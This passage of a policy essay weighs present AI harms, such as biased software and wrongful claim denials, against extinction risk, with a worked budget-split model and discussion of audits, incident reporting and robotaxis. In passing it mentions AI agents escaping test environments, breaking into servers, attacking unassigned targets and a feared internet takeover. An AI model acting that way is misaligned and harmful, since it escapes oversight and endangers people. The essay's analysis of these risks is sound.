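Even if interest in present harms had fallen, it would be hard to show that talk of extinction was the cause. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the success of ChatGPT may have caused both the rush of investment in AI and the fear of extinction. They accept that warnings could distract from current harms if they are very abstract and explicitly play those harms down.

Richards and colleagues also claim that making extinction a priority may weaken work on known risks, but that "The converse is not true". Yet their first premise is that attention is limited, and if so, time spent on biased software can't be spent on agents that escape their test environments. They can reply that work on present harms, such as manipulation, also reduces future danger. That is true of some measures, but it would have to be shown for each one.

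### Comparing the two kinds of harm

The third premise is partly moral, and judging it requires comparing the size of the harms, the quality of the evidence, how much good extra effort would do, and what we owe people who are suffering now.

Extinction is a far larger harm than the others, even after a large discount for uncertainty. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly output per head. In most of the scenarios he models, spending at least 1% of national output a year to reduce AI's existential risk is justified even without counting future generations. The result depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

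There is stronger evidence for present harms than for future ones. Richards and colleagues compare fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, answers that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". He suggests commercial aviation, with roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept. Ng's estimate of 1 in 10 million would just meet that limit, but the survey medians of 3% to 10% are 300,000 to 1 million times as high.

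Price gives a good reason to investigate the danger, but not to put it first. A hospital may test every patient with chest pain for a heart attack and still spend most of its budget on other illnesses.

The results of extra effort are also easier to judge when the harm is already happening. An agency that checks an insurer's software can see within a year whether the software wrongly refuses fewer claims, but nobody can observe an extinction that research prevented. Work on a neglected problem may still achieve more per dollar, because nobody has yet done the easy things.

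Many people also feel that they owe more to someone who is suffering now than to a larger number who might suffer later. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", told Reuters that ignoring active harms is "a privilege that some of us don't have". The duty is clearest for whoever caused the harm. A company whose software wrongly denied someone treatment owes that person a remedy, even if it also funds research on extinction. The duty gives less guidance to a government dividing money between harms it didn't cause. And if AI causes a catastrophe within ten years, most of its victims will be people alive today.

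### The longtermist reply

Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is among the most important things people can do now. Longtermists argue that extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations, perhaps trillions of people, from existing. On this view, reducing the risk even slightly matters more than preventing nearly any present harm. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, made the simpler point, in an interview that Silva quotes, that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter".

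Tegmark's point doesn't settle how to divide a budget. It applies equally to an asteroid strike, and we still have to consider how likely a harm is and how useful the spending would be. Someone wrongly jailed today because of a faulty face match has also lost those years, whatever happens later.

Gebru and colleagues call longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harms. Some philosophers deny that failing to bring people into existence wrongs anybody. Another objection is that nobody can predict what a policy will do over thousands of years. Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermist aims, but in *Longtermism's Limited Role* they object that longtermism implies governments should reduce the risk of extinction even if this requires extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They argue that no democratic government could adopt such a policy, and that governments don't need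 longtermism anyway, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

That answers the charge that only a believer in longtermism would worry about extinction. It doesn't show which precautions work.

### Dividing a budget

In an invented example, an agency has $100 million a year to divide between reducing present harms and early work to prevent the internet takeover that Amodei fears, which would cause a loss of $300 billion. Spending the whole budget on present harms would prevent $300 million of harm. Spending it all on preventing the takeover would avoid a small share of the $300 billion loss, if the takeover was going to happen. In both areas the agency funds the best projects first, so a quarter of the budget achieves half as much as the whole budget.

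Let *F* be the expected saving, in millions of dollars, from spending everything on the takeover. It equals the probability of the takeover, times the share of the loss that the work would prevent, times 300,000. If the agency spends a fraction *x* of its budget on the takeover, its total expected saving is:

*F*√*x* + 300√(1 − *x*)

The best split is the one at which the last dollar does equal good on both sides:

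*F* ÷ √*x* = 300 ÷ √(1 − *x*)

*x* = *F*² ÷ (*F*² + 300²)

The table gives the best amount to spend on the takeover. The rest goes to present harms.

| Probability of the takeover | Early work prevents 0.5% of the loss | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $6 million | $20 million | $50 million |
| 10% | $20 million | $50 million | $80 million |
| 20% | $50 million | $80 million | $94 million |

With a probability of 10% and a share of 1%, an even split works best, preventing $424 million of expected harm. Giving everything to either side would prevent only $300 million. So both camps would be wrong to demand the whole budget, as long as the first projects on each side are the most useful.

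Doubling the usefulness of early work has the same effect as doubling the probability of the harm. Two people who seem to disagree about the danger may instead disagree about whether anyone can do something useful about it yet. If Amodei is right that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much, the agency belonged in the left-hand column then and belongs further right today.

Extinction would mean a loss of $80,000 trillion, the figure used earlier for the 8 billion people alive today. With a loss that large, an equal split would be best even if the whole budget cut a 1% risk by only one part in 2.7 million. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so the calculation can't show whether the money would achieve it. An agency could reasonably reserve a fixed amount for people with a claim to help now and use a calculation like this one to divide only the rest.

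### Measures that serve both, and measures that compete

Some precautions can reduce both present and future harms. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers from AI safety and AI ethics and found that the two fields share many problems, including opaque models, weak testing and poor governance. Yet in 95.4% of the papers, the researchers didn't seriously engage with the other field's concerns.

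Compulsory incident reporting can serve both people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones, because the same office could collect reports of a chatbot that encouraged self-harm and of an agent that broke into a server. Its usefulness depends largely on what counts as an incident. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* describes state rules for advanced models that focus on outcomes such as weapons of mass destruction, more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A system that wrongly refused care to thousands of patients, one at a time, could stay below such a threshold.

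Outside audits work in a similar way. The Illinois bill requires yearly third-party audits of advanced models. An auditor with access to a model could test both whether it treats dialects unequally and whether it attacks targets nobody gave it, but only if the law requires both tests.

Gebru and colleagues ask that builders answer for what their systems produce. Liability comes close to this by making companies pay for harm they cause, and it also gives them a reason to prevent larger accidents. It works less well as the harm grows, because a company can't pay more than it has, and no one could be sued after human extinction.

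Other measures do force a choice. People who fear misuse want to restrict the release of model weights, while Richards and colleagues warn that such limits could reduce transparency and protect monopolies. Safety training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests may also make it treat some dialects worse. The people affected need to know what each side would lose. A better version may also reduce the conflict. For example, companies could test how a safety-trained model treats speakers of many dialects before they release it.

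### When the present harm is the old technology

With self-driving cars, the comparison can run the other way. The latest figures for American road deaths are lower than the roughly 40,000 a year that people often cite. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, estimates 36,640 deaths in 2025, down from 39,254 in 2024. In November, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* put deaths in the first half of 2026 at 16,750. Humans were driving in nearly all of these fatal crashes.

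Anyone who prioritizes documented harms over speculative ones has a reason to want safer robotaxis sooner, because the speculative harm here is an undiscovered software fault.

But the certainty of road deaths doesn't mean robotaxis will reduce them, and even Waymo hasn't yet shown that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. There are other ways to save lives on the roads. Yearly deaths fell by about 6,600 between 2021 and 2025, and robotaxis drove far too little to explain the change. The regulator is also supporting ambulance crews that give blood before patients reach hospital, and it cites research in which this cut deaths among severely bleeding patients by 37%. Robotaxis compete with such measures for public money and attention, just as work on extinction risks competes with work on biased software.
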